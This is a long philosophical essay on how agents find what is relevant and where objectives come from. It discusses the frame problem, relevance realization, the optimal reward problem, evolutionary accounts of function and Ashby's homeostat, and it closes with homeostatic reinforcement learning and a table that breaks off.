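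Logicians therefore developed non-monotonic systems, in which new information can cancel old conclusions. Some early attempts gave strange results. In a case that Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published in 1987, someone loads a gun, waits and then shoots a man. The man should die. But a program that only minimizes exceptions to the default finds another history equally good, because each contains one exception. In that other history, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the man survives.

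Later systems avoid this result. Raymond Reiter's solution uses one axiom for each property, however many actions there are. For example, an object is blue after an action if and only if the action turned it blue, or it was already blue and the action did not give it another colour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the technical problem is now more or less solved.

The default that most actions leave most things as they were still depends on a sensible list of properties. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. If being a fridgeon counts as a property, turning off the fridge changes a property of every particle in the universe, and the default no longer holds. Logic can handle fridgeons with a single axiom. But we leave them out because they interest no one, so whoever draws up the list has already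 judged what is relevant.

### Three robots and a bomb

In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett introduces a wider problem with a story about robots. A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this but does not work out that pulling the wagon will also bring out the bomb.

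The designers build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its actions before it acts. It proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off as the robot is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels. The next model, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room doing nothing. When the designers shout at it to act, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications it has found irrelevant, and the bomb goes off again.

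All three robots have the same clear goal. In one sense, the goal and the facts together settle what is relevant. The bomb's position is relevant because it affects whether the battery survives, and the colour of the walls is not. But the robots can't use this to choose which facts to examine, because they have to examine a fact to find out whether it is relevant. A goal can therefore determine which facts are relevant without giving the agent a way to find them in time.

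A solution to the logical problem would help R1D1 a little, because the robot would no longer have to prove that the walls keep their colour. But the turning of the wheels is a real effect of pulling the wagon, and a robot could go on deducing such effects for a very long time. Dennett also imagines that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every outcome, such as 0.7864 that the wheels will make a noise and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. R1D1 still has to find the fact about the bomb among all the others. Dennett concludes that the wider problem is more than the old problem of induction, which is about what to believe on the evidence, because R1D1 already believes everything it should.

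Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, considers the philosophers' objections only superficially related to the original difficulty. The two problems are distinct, since a system could have a perfectly economical set of axioms and still fail to find the one it needs. But that is no reason to dismiss the wider problem, which the logicians' success does not solve.

Many programs use a simple method that McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. They update the facts that an action directly changes and leave the rest alone. A robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard records the cup's new position. This is quick, but if there was a spoon in the cup, the robot's records still place the spoon in the cupboard. R1 made the same kind of mistake with the bomb.

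### The regress

Suppose the designers give their next robot a rule to check what is in or on anything it moves. This would have saved R1. But the rule would also make the robot check every book before moving a bookcase, and it would not cover a broom propping open a window. The robot needs to know when to apply this rule and when to use another, which depends on the situation.

The same action can have different relevant consequences in different situations. When a robot takes a cup out of the cupboard, the relevant consequence may be that it can now fill the cup, if it is making tea, or that it can now wipe the shelf, if it is cleaning the cupboard. It might recognise which situation it is in from a kettle or a cloth. But the kitchen has countless other features, so the robot must first select those relevant to recognising its situation. A rule for selecting them would be right in some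 situations and wrong in others. The robot would have to recognise these wider situations too, again from relevant features, and so on without end. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of artificial intelligence, called this a regress of contexts.

Giving the robot a goal helps with part of this. If someone has told it to make tea, it does not have to infer the task from the kettle. But the instruction does not list the facts that bear on it. There may be a spoon in the cup, the milk may be sour, and the smell in the kitchen may be gas. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver avoided the regress because someone had filled in its table of relevant operators in advance.

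Because of the regress, a system cannot choose everything by rules that it has also chosen. Selecting relevant facts may still be possible, because some responses can be built in. A bacterium's receptors, for example, respond to sugar and not to the colour of the dish, without the bacterium choosing a rule. A defender of rules can therefore say that the regress ends in rules the system follows without having chosen them. Critics on Dreyfus's side reply that such rules have worked only in narrow domains such as chess, where a programmer knows in advance everything that could matter. It is then hard to explain how a fixed starting point can lead to behaviour as flexible as ours.

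### Fodor and Dreyfus

Fodor thought this flexibility has no limit that we could state in advance. When people decide what to believe, anything they know might turn out to bear on anything else. A detective investigating a murder may have no reason to think about Tuesday's pollen count until a suspect with severe hay fever claims to have spent that afternoon asleep in a meadow. The pollen count may then break his alibi. Nobody could have marked it as relevant beforehand, because its relevance depends on what else the detective believes.

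Searching a large memory quickly does not solve the problem of deciding what is relevant. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but someone has to think of searching for them together. Fodor compared the problem to Hamlet's problem of "when to stop thinking" and considered it a fundamental obstacle to explaining belief and decision as computation.

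His argument shows that no fixed boundary around the relevant facts will always be right, but it does not follow that a mind has to consider everything. Detectives often overlook pollen counts. A theory of human thinking should allow for that, and it also has to explain why detectives sometimes think of them.

Drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, Dreyfus argued that people with bodies, needs and skills already experience things as mattering. He rejected the assumption that a mind starts with neutral facts and then works out which ones matter. The tap stands out immediately to a thirsty person, who does not have to survey the kitchen and infer that it is relevant. Dreyfus looked to Walter Freeman's work on the brain for a possible mechanism. On this account, past experience shapes the brain's activity so that it tends to settle into one of several stable patterns. These patterns classify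 the possible responses to a situation, so the brain does not need to look up what the situation means.

This plausibly describes much everyday behaviour, but it works less well for the detective, whose needs and habits do not make the pollen count stand out. Dreyfus held that familiarity with the world lets us step back in such cases and figure out what is relevant, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he did not explain how. His account also starts from concerns such as thirst, so it explains relevance by what already matters to the person.

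### Four replies

One reply to Fodor is that people use *heuristics*, rules that take little thought and usually work. Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank suggested that people store stereotyped situations, which Minsky called frames and Schank called scripts. Someone who knows how restaurants work can expect a menu and a bill without thinking about it, and notices if there is no menu. Dennett agrees that stereotypes can direct attention automatically, but observes that programs based on them recover badly when events do not fit. Fodor objects that pointing out that people stop thinking somewhere does not explain where they stop.

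Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that explaining relevance by heuristics is circular. To apply a heuristic, an agent must recognise that its situation resembles earlier ones, so it must already have picked out the relevant features. This is a good objection to heuristics that an agent chooses, but not to those that work automatically. A frog that snaps at anything small, dark and moving does not classify its situation first. Its heuristic avoids the circularity but is inflexible, so the frog will also snap at a pellet. We call the heuristic good only because the frog needs food.

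Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson developed a theory of relevance to explain communication. In their theory, information is more relevant to a person the greater its effect on what the person believes, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. Suppose a passenger is waiting for the 9.15 train. "The 9.15 is cancelled" has a large effect for little effort. "Either the 9.15 is cancelled or 17 times 3 is 52" leads to the same conclusion, but it is less relevant because the passenger has to do some arithmetic first. A long history of the station takes even more effort and makes no difference to the passenger's plans.

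One objection is that nobody can know the effect of information before processing it. Sperber and Wilson answer that people do not calculate the trade-off in advance. They consider whatever comes to mind most easily and stop when they have found as much relevance as they expected. But this works well only if the right things come to mind easily, and why they do is a large part of what needs explaining. The theory also counts only worthwhile effects, those that serve the person's cognitive functions or goals. Otherwise, memorising the serial number of every carriage would count as finding a great deal of relevant information.

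In *Applying Global Workspace Theory to the Frame Problem* (2005), Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars propose that the brain searches its information in parallel rather than one item at a time. In global workspace theory, many specialised processes run at once and compete for access to a shared workspace, which broadcasts the winner's contribution to all the others. If R1 worked this way, every process would receive the robot's plan to pull the wagon. A process that tracks which objects rest on others could then add that the bomb would move with the wagon. Once that was broadcast, a process that detects danger could stop the plan. No central process would have to select in advance which specialised processes to consult.

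This answers the worry about time well, since a thousand checks in parallel take about as long as one. It is less helpful in explaining which process should win the competition. If the process that predicts the noise of the wheels beats the one that has detected the bomb, R1 will still blow itself up. Something has to strengthen the signal about the bomb, and the reason to strengthen it is that R1 needs the battery.

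Learning from data can set these strengths. A neural network starts with arbitrary connections and adjusts them to reduce its errors, so it comes to rely on the inputs that help and ignore the rest. If researchers train one network to count the cars in a set of street photographs and another to name the season, the first will come to depend on the road and the second on the trees. This may be the best practical answer to the regress, because nobody has to write a rule for selecting what is relevant. Systems trained on large amounts of text now handle many everyday situations for which no programmer wrote rules.

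But the two networks pay attention to different things because the researchers measured their errors differently. That measure of error is an objective, and it came from outside the networks. Jaeger and colleagues make a similar point about systems that learn without labelled examples, where the problem is still framed from outside, but indirectly. (They also make the much stronger claim that no algorithm could fully capture how organisms find what is relevant.) Learning explains how an objective comes to determine what a system attends to, but it needs an objective to start with.

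### Balancing opposed tendencies

Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards (2012), in *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science*, argue that many problems in the study of the mind depend on explaining how agents find what is relevant, a process they call *relevance realization*. They compare relevance with evolutionary fitness. Biologists explain fitness by describing natural selection, the process that adapts animals to their environments, because no trait makes an animal fit in every environment. In their view, relevant things likewise have no property in common, so a theory of relevance should describe the process that keeps adjusting what an agent attends to.

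Jaeger and colleagues describe the proposed process as *opponent processing*. The agent has tendencies that pull in opposite directions, and the balance between them shifts with the circumstances. It trades off efficiency against keeping resources in reserve for surprises, focusing its attention against spreading it, and exploiting what it knows against exploring.

The trade-off between exploiting and exploring is easy to work through with numbers. Suppose a bird knows a bush where it gets 6 berries on every visit. It has never tried a second bush, which has a one in four chance of giving 10 berries a visit and otherwise gives 2. The average for the second bush is 4, so a bird with time for only one more visit should go to the bush it knows. With more time, what it learns from a first visit becomes useful, because it can stay if the new bush is good and go back if it is not. After the first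 visit it can then expect an average of 7 berries each time. Over n visits, the totals are:

- exploiting: 6n
- exploring first: 4 + 7(n − 1)

Over three visits, exploring first and exploiting both give 18 berries. Over ten visits, exploring first gives 67 and exploiting gives 60. The second bush is therefore worth the bird's attention in the morning but not just before dark, although nothing about the bush has changed.

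A real bird does not know these probabilities, but with opponent processing it might not need to. Suppose each poor visit strengthens its tendency to look elsewhere, each good visit strengthens its tendency to stay, and approaching darkness favours staying. Its behaviour could then come fairly close to the best policy without any rule for deciding which bushes are relevant. This avoids the regress in the same way as the frog's heuristic, but it is more flexible because the balance between the two tendencies can keep changing.

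The bird's tendencies still need a standard for judging a visit good or poor, and here the standard is berries. If the bird were collecting twigs for a nest, the same visits would shift the balance differently. Jaeger and colleagues, including Vervaeke himself, accept this criticism. They write that the 2012 account presupposes an agent with goals, which may be acceptable for human beings but leaves open where the goals of organisms come from.

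### From attention to preference

So far the goal has come first, and the problem has been to find what is relevant to it. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010) reverses this order. Standard economic theory, like the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, treats preferences as fixed and given. Dietrich and List instead derive them from which properties of the options an agent focuses on.

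Their model has two parts. The agent's *motivational state*, M, is the set of properties that count for the agent at the moment. The *weighing relation* ranks combinations of properties and stays the same when M changes. The agent prefers one option to another according to how the weighing relation ranks the properties in M that each of them has:

x is at least as good as y in state M if and only if {properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has}

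A version of their own example has three options: an oatcake that is healthy but not sweet, a chocolate cake that is sweet but not healthy, and a cheese pastry that is neither. The agent's weighing relation ranks healthy and sweet together highest, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither.

| Properties that count | Resulting preferences |
|---|---|
| Sweet and healthy | Oatcake, then chocolate cake, then cheese pastry |
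| Only sweet | Chocolate cake, then the other two equally |
| Only healthy | Oatcake, then the other two equally |
| Neither | All three equally |

If the agent stops thinking about health, the chocolate cake moves from second place to first, even though neither the food nor the weighing relation has changed. Dietrich and List describe someone who used to choose rich food and, after suffering from gallstones, thinks only about whether food is healthy.

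An economist might reply that the patient's preferences were stable all along and that the gallstones just provided new information about rich food. This may well be right about gallstones, but it fits another of Dietrich and List's cases less well. A man fighting an alcohol addiction expects to be tempted if he enters a bar, so he stays out to avoid the preferences he would form there. He expects wine's attractive properties to start to count for him inside, though he does not expect to learn anything new about wine.

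The model rules out some patterns of preference, although it could seem to explain anything, since one can always suppose that the agent was thinking about something else. Dietrich and List prove that, if the range of possible states meets a structural condition, preferences fit the model exactly when they obey two axioms. The first is that an agent must be indifferent between options that have the same properties in M. The second is that if a new property starts to count but neither of two options has it, the agent's preference between them must stay the same. In the example, starting to care about sweetness cannot change how the agent ranks the oatcake against the cheese pastry, because neither is sweet. If someone's ranking did change, and we had good evidence that only sweetness had been added, the model would be wrong about that person.

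Dietrich and List leave it to psychology to explain why some properties count for a person and others do not. Their notion also differs from the kind of relevance the robots had to judge, because a property can count for someone without bearing on anything they were trying to do. For example, a shopper who came in for bread may notice how good the cakes look. The model shows how noticing such a property can give someone a new goal.

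Goals and attention can therefore influence each other. A painter who happens to notice shadows may start wanting to paint them, and will then notice more of them. This isn't contradictory, because each step comes after the one before. But noticing produces a preference only through the weighing relation, which is a given in the model. If that relation ranked every combination of properties equally, the agent would be indifferent between the three foods no matter how closely it examined them.

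## Can natural selection explain where objectives come from?

Natural selection is the most obvious outside source for objectives that no engineer or experimenter supplied. Birds that took no interest in food left few descendants, so the birds alive today judge a bush by whether it has berries. But selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, so a good explanation has to include why it would produce animals that pursue something else, such as berries.

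### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turn this into a mathematical problem with two separate measures. A *fitness function*, F, scores an agent's whole life and stands in for reproductive success. A reward function, r, supplies the numbers that the agent learns from while it lives. To test a candidate r, a computer draws an environment at random from some range, lets an agent learn there with that reward for a lifetime, and calculates the fitness of the resulting history, h. It repeats this many times and takes the average. The *optimal reward function* is the candidate with the highest average:

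r* = argmax E[F(h)], over all r in R

R is the set of candidate rewards, and E averages over the environments and over chance events within each life. Some candidates copy fitness, giving more reward whenever fitness rises. By definition, the optimal reward never does worse than these, but only experiments can show whether it does better.

In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners differ between environments. Fitness rises by one for each step on which the agent is not hungry, and drinking adds nothing. But a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on hunger and thirst. The best one gives a hungry agent −0.05 if it is also thirsty and −0.01 if it is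 not, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward function that beat the best of those that copied fitness also penalised thirst. Some others kept the agent free of thirst for much more of its life, but it then ate too little.

The agent learns by trial and error, so a built-in penalty for thirst saves it from having to discover that it must drink in order to eat. An agent that understood its world would drink without the penalty.

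In another simulation, the food is in two boxes. Once the agent starts to open a box, it has one step to eat before the food escapes. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first half of a 20,000-step life, so the agent can't gain any fitness in that time. The best of about 54,000 reward functions still gives a hungry agent −0.01 when one box is half open and −0.05 otherwise. The agent therefore plays with the empty boxes, and when food appears it already knows where they are and how to open them. An agent whose reward copies fitness only starts learning this once the food appears.

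The largest difference comes from a later experiment by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated bird searches three dead-end corridors for a worm that it cannot see until it is on the same square. Whenever it eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The candidate rewards combine a payment for eating with a bonus for doing something the bird has not done recently in that place. The bonus is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action there, so it is 0 after one step and 0.9 after ten. Over 10,000 steps, the birds ate:

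| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on the bonus | Average number of worms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of fitness | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. It expected worms where it had found them before, and when they were not there, it got no reward for looking elsewhere. The best reward put nearly seven times as much weight on novelty as on food, even though only food counted towards fitness.

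### Why limited learners do better with other goals

The obvious explanation for these results is that the agents are limited. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* by letting the bird see the worm and varying how many steps ahead it could plan. The bird never needs to plan more than eight steps ahead to reach the worm. If it can't plan, it moves at random whatever its reward. If it plans eight or more steps ahead, no other reward can beat the copy of fitness. At depths in between, the novelty bonus helps a great deal, in some cases as much as planning two steps further would.

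Agents with different limits need different goals. In another of their experiments, a dark room covers two adjoining squares, and the agent's sensors cannot tell it which one it is on. An agent rewarded only for eating keeps going in and coming out on the same side. The best reward penalises being in places where the agent's predictions tend to fail, so the agent takes the long way round the room, which an observer might take for fear of the dark. It eats more than six times as often as the agent rewarded only for eating, and comes within about one per cent of the best known behaviour.

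Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from goals that differ from its designer's. They do not prove this, but it fits the planning experiment. The conjecture also explains why animals might want food, sex and play rather than descendants as such. An animal that knew exactly how its actions affected its number of descendants could try to increase that number directly. Real animals cannot know this, so they do better if they start life wanting things that usually lead to descendants.

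Singh and colleagues review evidence suggesting that curiosity is not a goal that each animal derives from hunger by learning that exploring leads to food. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar place instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to get there. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that it brings rewards. A signal that an animal values only because it predicts food loses its appeal if food stops following it, whereas exploring keeps its appeal.

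The simulations show that selection could have produced such goals, but they do not reproduce selection. Singh and colleagues searched through a fixed list of rewards, whereas natural selection compares only the variants that happen to exist. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* points out that searching such a list does not scale to larger problems. The researchers also decided what would count as fitness. Sorg and colleagues use the same mathematics for a human designer who wants worms eaten, where F is the designer's objective. If F always had to be somebody's objective, the optimal reward problem would explain one objective by another.

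### Evolution without a score

A simulation by Ackley and Littman (1991) comes closer to natural selection because it has no such score. Each agent inherits two neural networks. One chooses actions and changes as the agent learns. The other rates how good the current situation is and stays fixed throughout the agent's life. The agent learns to repeat actions that lead to higher-rated situations, so the rating network supplies its goals. Agents that get enough food and avoid danger live long enough to reproduce, and their offspring inherit both networks with small random changes.

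Suppose a mutation makes an agent's rating network give low ratings to being near food. The agent will become good at avoiding food, and it will starve. The goal then disappears from the population without anyone having to judge it bad. Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution were more successful at surviving to the end of the simulation than populations with only one. They ran one well-adapted population far beyond that point, and it eventually died out.

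The programmers still decided what food does for an agent and what kills it. But these are facts about the simulated world, like the fact that sugar contains energy, and they do not specify what an agent should want. The simulation is therefore a good reply to the claim that an objective must come from something that already has one, because it shows that differences in survival are enough to shape what a learner finds good.

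Selection, however, depends on reproduction as well as survival. In a simulation by Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008), agents had to learn while keeping up their energy. When energy was their only reward, they lost interest in mating, so a population of them could be very good at staying alive and still leave no descendants. They regained interest once mating had its own reward.

### Can a single reward represent biological goals?

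In all of Singh's experiments, one number at each step represents all of the agent's goals. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that biological goals do not fit this form. They accept that an organism could combine many drives into one number, but they argue that biological goals violate two of the axioms behind the reward hypothesis, completeness (any two prospects can be compared) and independence (mixing the same alternative into two prospects never changes which is better).

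Hamidi and Deacon base their argument about completeness on an organism's ultimate goal, which they take to be persisting long enough to replicate. Evolution produces both grass and grasshoppers, and there is no fact about which is better. An organism also either persists long enough or doesn't, rather than maximising its persistence. They conclude that this goal has no complete ordering, so no reward can represent it.

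This does not follow. Completeness concerns how one agent ranks its own prospects, so a grasshopper can have complete preferences even if no one can rank it against grass. A goal that is either met or not met also has a simple complete ordering, in which all histories that meet it are equally good and better than all the others. If the organism also prefers whichever gamble gives it the better chance of replicating, a reward of 1 for replicating and 0 otherwise represents its preferences exactly.

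Their argument about independence is better. Physiological variables have lethal limits, so Hamidi and Deacon treat drives as constraints to satisfy. One of their examples is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a budget. Suppose the animal wants as many berries as it can get, provided that its chance of being caught is at most 5 per cent:

| Plan | Expected berries | Chance of being caught |
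|---|---|---|
| Meadow | 10 | 10% |
| Wood | 3 | 4% |
| Stay in the burrow | 0 | 0% |
| Toss a coin between meadow and burrow | 5 | 5% |
| Toss a coin between wood and burrow | 1.5 | 2% |

The wood is better than the meadow, because the meadow is over the budget. But if the animal tosses a coin and stays in the burrow on heads, going to the meadow on tails is better than going to the wood. Mixing in the burrow reverses the preference, which the independence axiom forbids. The best plan is the coin toss between the meadow and the burrow, but no reward can make that plan strictly best, because the expected reward of a coin toss is the average of its two options' expected rewards. A reward of one point per berry minus one point per percentage point of risk makes the meadow, the burrow and the coin toss equally good.

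So some goals of this form do not fit a single reward, as Bowling and colleagues had already recognised. It is less clear that animals have such goals. The example depends on a limit on the *chance* of being caught, whereas lethal limits apply to what happens to a body. An animal dies if it gets too hot, and a reward function can represent death as a state with no further rewards, just as it can represent a robot's flat battery. It is also not obvious why selection would favour a sharp limit on risk, since an animal that took a 5.1 per cent risk for twice the food might well leave more descendants than one that took a 4.9 per cent risk.

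Hamidi and Deacon also cite findings that individual dopamine neurons respond to different features of a reward. This is evidence about how brains process rewards, but neurons carrying different signals could still produce choices that satisfy every axiom. Showing that an animal's goals violate the independence axiom would take evidence about its choices, such as a preference that reverses when an experimenter mixes in a safe option.

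### Purposes from ancestry

Even if selection causes an animal to have certain goals, we can still ask whether it gives the animal a standard of success or only produces certain behaviour. The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that a trait's purpose is the effect for which selection favoured it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) quotes a similar definition from Karen Neander. Roughly, an organ's function is whatever organs of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors reproduce, and so led selection to favour the genes for them. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestors reproduce, so pumping is the heart's function.

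This account explains how something can malfunction. A damaged pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because earlier pineal glands were selected for doing so. Functions can also be lost, as when penguins' wings evolved into flippers that no longer have the function of flight. Some philosophers explain such losses by counting only recent selection. Millikan adds that something new can take its function from the mechanism that produced it. A squirrel's memory of where it buried a particular nut has the function of leading the squirrel back to that nut, although no ancestor had that memory.

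On this view, a bacterium fails if it swims towards a chemical that fits its sugar receptors but does not feed it. The failure follows from facts about the bacterium's ancestry, so it is not just a convenient way for biologists to talk. But defenders of the view usually treat such standards as descriptions of what a trait did in the past that made it spread, and it doesn't follow that anything ought to happen now.

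Meeting the standard also need not be good for the individual. A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, but selection favoured stinging because it helps the colony protect its honey and queen. The bee has succeeded if success means fulfilling functions like this one, but failed if it means continuing to live. Selection explains why the bee stings, but not which of these standards is the bee's own.

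### Swampman

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, rearranging molecules into an exact duplicate of him. Swampman walks out of the swamp, asks for a drink and goes to Davidson's house. He would react to thirst, pain and jokes just as Davidson would, but he has no ancestors, and nothing about him is the result of selection. On Millikan's account, his heart therefore has no function when he first appears, and neither does anything in his brain. Theories that base the content of thoughts and desires on such functions imply that he does not want the drink. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* lists the theories of Millikan, Neander, David Papineau and Fred Dretske among those challenged by the intuition that Swampman's mental states do have content.

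One reply is to accept that Swampman has no desires. Defenders say that they are trying to discover what desires really are, as chemists discovered what water is, and that recognising desires in everyday life does not make us experts on their nature. Just as a liquid could look and taste like water without being water, Swampman could behave as if he were thirsty without wanting anything. This reply is consistent, but chemists had independent reasons to identify water with H₂O. We would need a similarly good reason to think that desires depend more on history than on everything Davidson and Swampman have in common.

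Another reply is that Swampman soon acquires a history. Dretske and others allow functions to come from learning, and Justin Garson argues that a brain's keeping some connections and losing others can count as selection. After a few days of finding taps, Swampman's habit of going to the kitchen might have the function of getting him water. But he learns the habit because water relieves his thirst. If he doesn't want anything on the first day, it is hard to see why finding a tap would count as a success he could learn from.

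One could also drop the requirement of a history. On the systemic account, which the philosopher Robert Cummins developed, a part's function is its contribution to some activity of the whole system. Swampman's heart then has the function of pumping blood as soon as he exists, because it contributes to his circulation. But a heart also contributes to dying when it stops. Someone has to choose which activity to analyse, so the standard depends on an observer's interests.

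A more realistic case raises the same problem. Suppose a mutation gives one bacterium a receptor for a sugar its ancestors could not detect. The receptor leads the bacterium to food, and it thrives. Its receptor does not yet have the function of detecting that sugar, because selection has not had time to favour it, though its descendants' receptors will. Yet the sugar feeds the first bacterium as well as it feeds its descendants. This suggests that selection explains how such receptors became common, and that something else makes finding the sugar a success.

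### What selection takes for granted

Hamidi and Deacon think that this "something else" must come before evolution. They describe a chain in which each explanation of goals depends on another. Reinforcement learning takes reward as given. Theories of bodily regulation derive reward from setpoints, the levels that a body works to maintain, such as those of temperature and water, and attribute the setpoints to evolution. But evolution by natural selection requires things that already maintain and copy themselves, with variations that their descendants inherit. Evolution has no goals of its own to pass on, so they conclude that the chain cannot end with evolution.

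They look for its end in the physics of systems that do work to keep themselves from falling apart. Their model is Deacon's autogen, a hypothetical pair of chemical processes in which each maintains the conditions the other needs. They think a theory of this kind is necessary to explain agency, but admit that it would not be enough to explain agency in humans.

This is too demanding as a general objection to evolutionary explanation, because a causal explanation does not have to explain its own preconditions. An investigator who traces a house fire to a faulty heater has explained the fire without explaining where the oxygen came from. Similarly, selection can explain why a bacterium swims towards sugar and not towards salt without explaining how life began. If an explanation had to cover its own preconditions, none would be complete, including one that ended in thermodynamics.

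The objection is much stronger if the question is how objectives arose at all. If self-maintaining systems can succeed or fail at something even before selection acts on them, then selection modified objectives that already existed. It would explain why living things have the particular goals they do, but not why they have goals at all.

Selection may not need self-maintaining systems. In the 1960s, Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put viral RNA into test tubes with the enzyme that copies it. Over many transfers from tube to tube, selection made the strands shorter and they were copied faster, though they did nothing to maintain themselves. Ackley and Littman's agents also evolved without building their own bodies. Hamidi and Deacon could answer that in both cases people supplied the copying machinery, which early life had to do without. This is a good answer about the history of life, but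 it is weaker as a claim about what selection requires in principle. They themselves suggest that selection might act on patterns of activity in a brain, which the rest of the body keeps alive.

If copying without self-maintenance came first, natural selection might have produced the first systems with anything at stake, and evolution would then explain even the earliest objectives. If self-maintenance came first, the answer depends on whether a chemical system that keeps itself together is thereby succeeding at something. Those who think it is will say that the earliest cells had a task before natural selection began.

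## Can objectives be derived from keeping the body within bounds?

An animal dies if its temperature, blood pressure or blood sugar moves too far from normal. Its objectives may come from the need to keep such quantities within limits. Food would then be valuable because it helps do this, and anything else the animal wants would be valuable for the same reason. Researchers have built machines and mathematical models on this idea since the 1940s, and each one needs some source for the limits.

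### A machine that rewires itself

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) uses the term *essential variables* for the quantities most closely tied to an animal's survival. He contrasts a drop in systolic blood pressure from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, which soon kills a man, with a haircut from four inches to one, which changes nothing important. Essential variables are also tied to one another. When a rat's pulse stops, its breathing soon stops, its body cools to room temperature and bacteria multiply in its tissues. An animal survives as long as no essential variable leaves its limits.

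Ashby, a psychiatrist, wanted to know how a brain that works mechanically can learn behaviour that suits its surroundings. One of his examples is *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube. The biologist Herbert Jennings sent a cloud of carmine particles at one. It bent to one side, and when the particles kept coming, it briefly reversed the beating of the tiny hairs that draw in water. When that also failed, it contracted into its tube for about half a minute at a time. Eventually it broke loose and swam away. Ashby hypothesised that such an animal changes its way of behaving whenever an essential variable goes out of bounds, and stops changing when the variable returns.

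In 1948 Ashby built a machine, the *homeostat*, that works on this principle. It has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sends out a current that depends on how far its magnet has turned from the centre, and these currents push the other magnets. With some wirings the magnets settle at the centre, and with others they swing further and further out. Each unit also has a switch with 25 positions, which change the direction and strength of the currents it receives, using values he took from a table of random numbers. The four switches allow 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. When a magnet turns about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and that unit's switch steps from one position to the next until it reaches one that brings the magnet back.

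In one test, Ashby reversed a connection so that a stable magnet became unstable. The first new switch position happened to restore stability. He reversed the connection again, and this time three positions failed before the fourth succeeded. He also tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, which he had not thought of doing when he built the machine. The homeostat reached a wiring that was stable with the fibre in place but unstable once he removed it. An ordinary automatic pilot with its connections to the ailerons reversed would roll the plane further and further over, but one built like the homeostat would change its own connections until the plane flew level.

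The homeostat therefore finds wirings that nobody specified, but Ashby set its goal when he chose the angle at which the relays close. If he had made them close near the centre, the same random search would have looked for wirings that kept the magnets away from the centre. A magnet out at 60 degrees makes a switch step but doesn't harm the machine.

*Stentor* has two kinds of limit, one at which it starts to change its behaviour and another at which it dies. Ashby notes that the first has to come before the second, so if *Stentor* reacted only after the particles had done fatal damage, we could say that its trigger was too late. The homeostat has only one kind of limit, so we can't say that its 45-degree trigger is in the wrong place without asking what Ashby wanted.

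The lethal limits depend on what we have decided to study, so they are not the animal's own standard. Ashby thinks an experimenter can discover them objectively, by disturbing members of a species in many ways and watching which disturbances die away and which grow until the animal turns into something very different. This works well enough in practice. But a dead horse is also a physical system, and its temperature is steadier relative to the room than a live horse's. We can count the change from one to the other as a failure, and not just as a change, only if we have already decided that we are studying a horse. Ashby says as much when he writes that the variables and their limits are fixed once we have named the species. He also remarks that a live horse and a dead one fetch different prices, but that difference reflects what buyers value.

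### Reward as a reduction in drive

The homeostat searches at random, which would be a slow way to find food. A reinforcement learning agent learns much faster but needs a reward. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) combine the two approaches by calculating the reward from the state of the body.

The animal's *drive* D is a measure of how far its body is from the setpoints of all its regulated quantities, such as water and glucose, taken together:

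D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the current level of the first quantity and h₁* is its setpoint. The numbers n and m control how steeply drive rises. The reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

If n and m are both 2, drive is ordinary straight-line distance. Suppose an animal lacks 3 units of water and 4 units of food. Its drive is √(9 + 16) = 5. A drink of 3 units removes the first deficit and leaves a drive of 4, so the drink's reward is 1. The same drink has a different reward if the body is in a different state:

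| State of the animal | Drive before the drink | Drive after the drink | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks 3 units of water and 4 of food | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Lacks 3 units of water only | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| At both setpoints | 0 | 3 | −3 |

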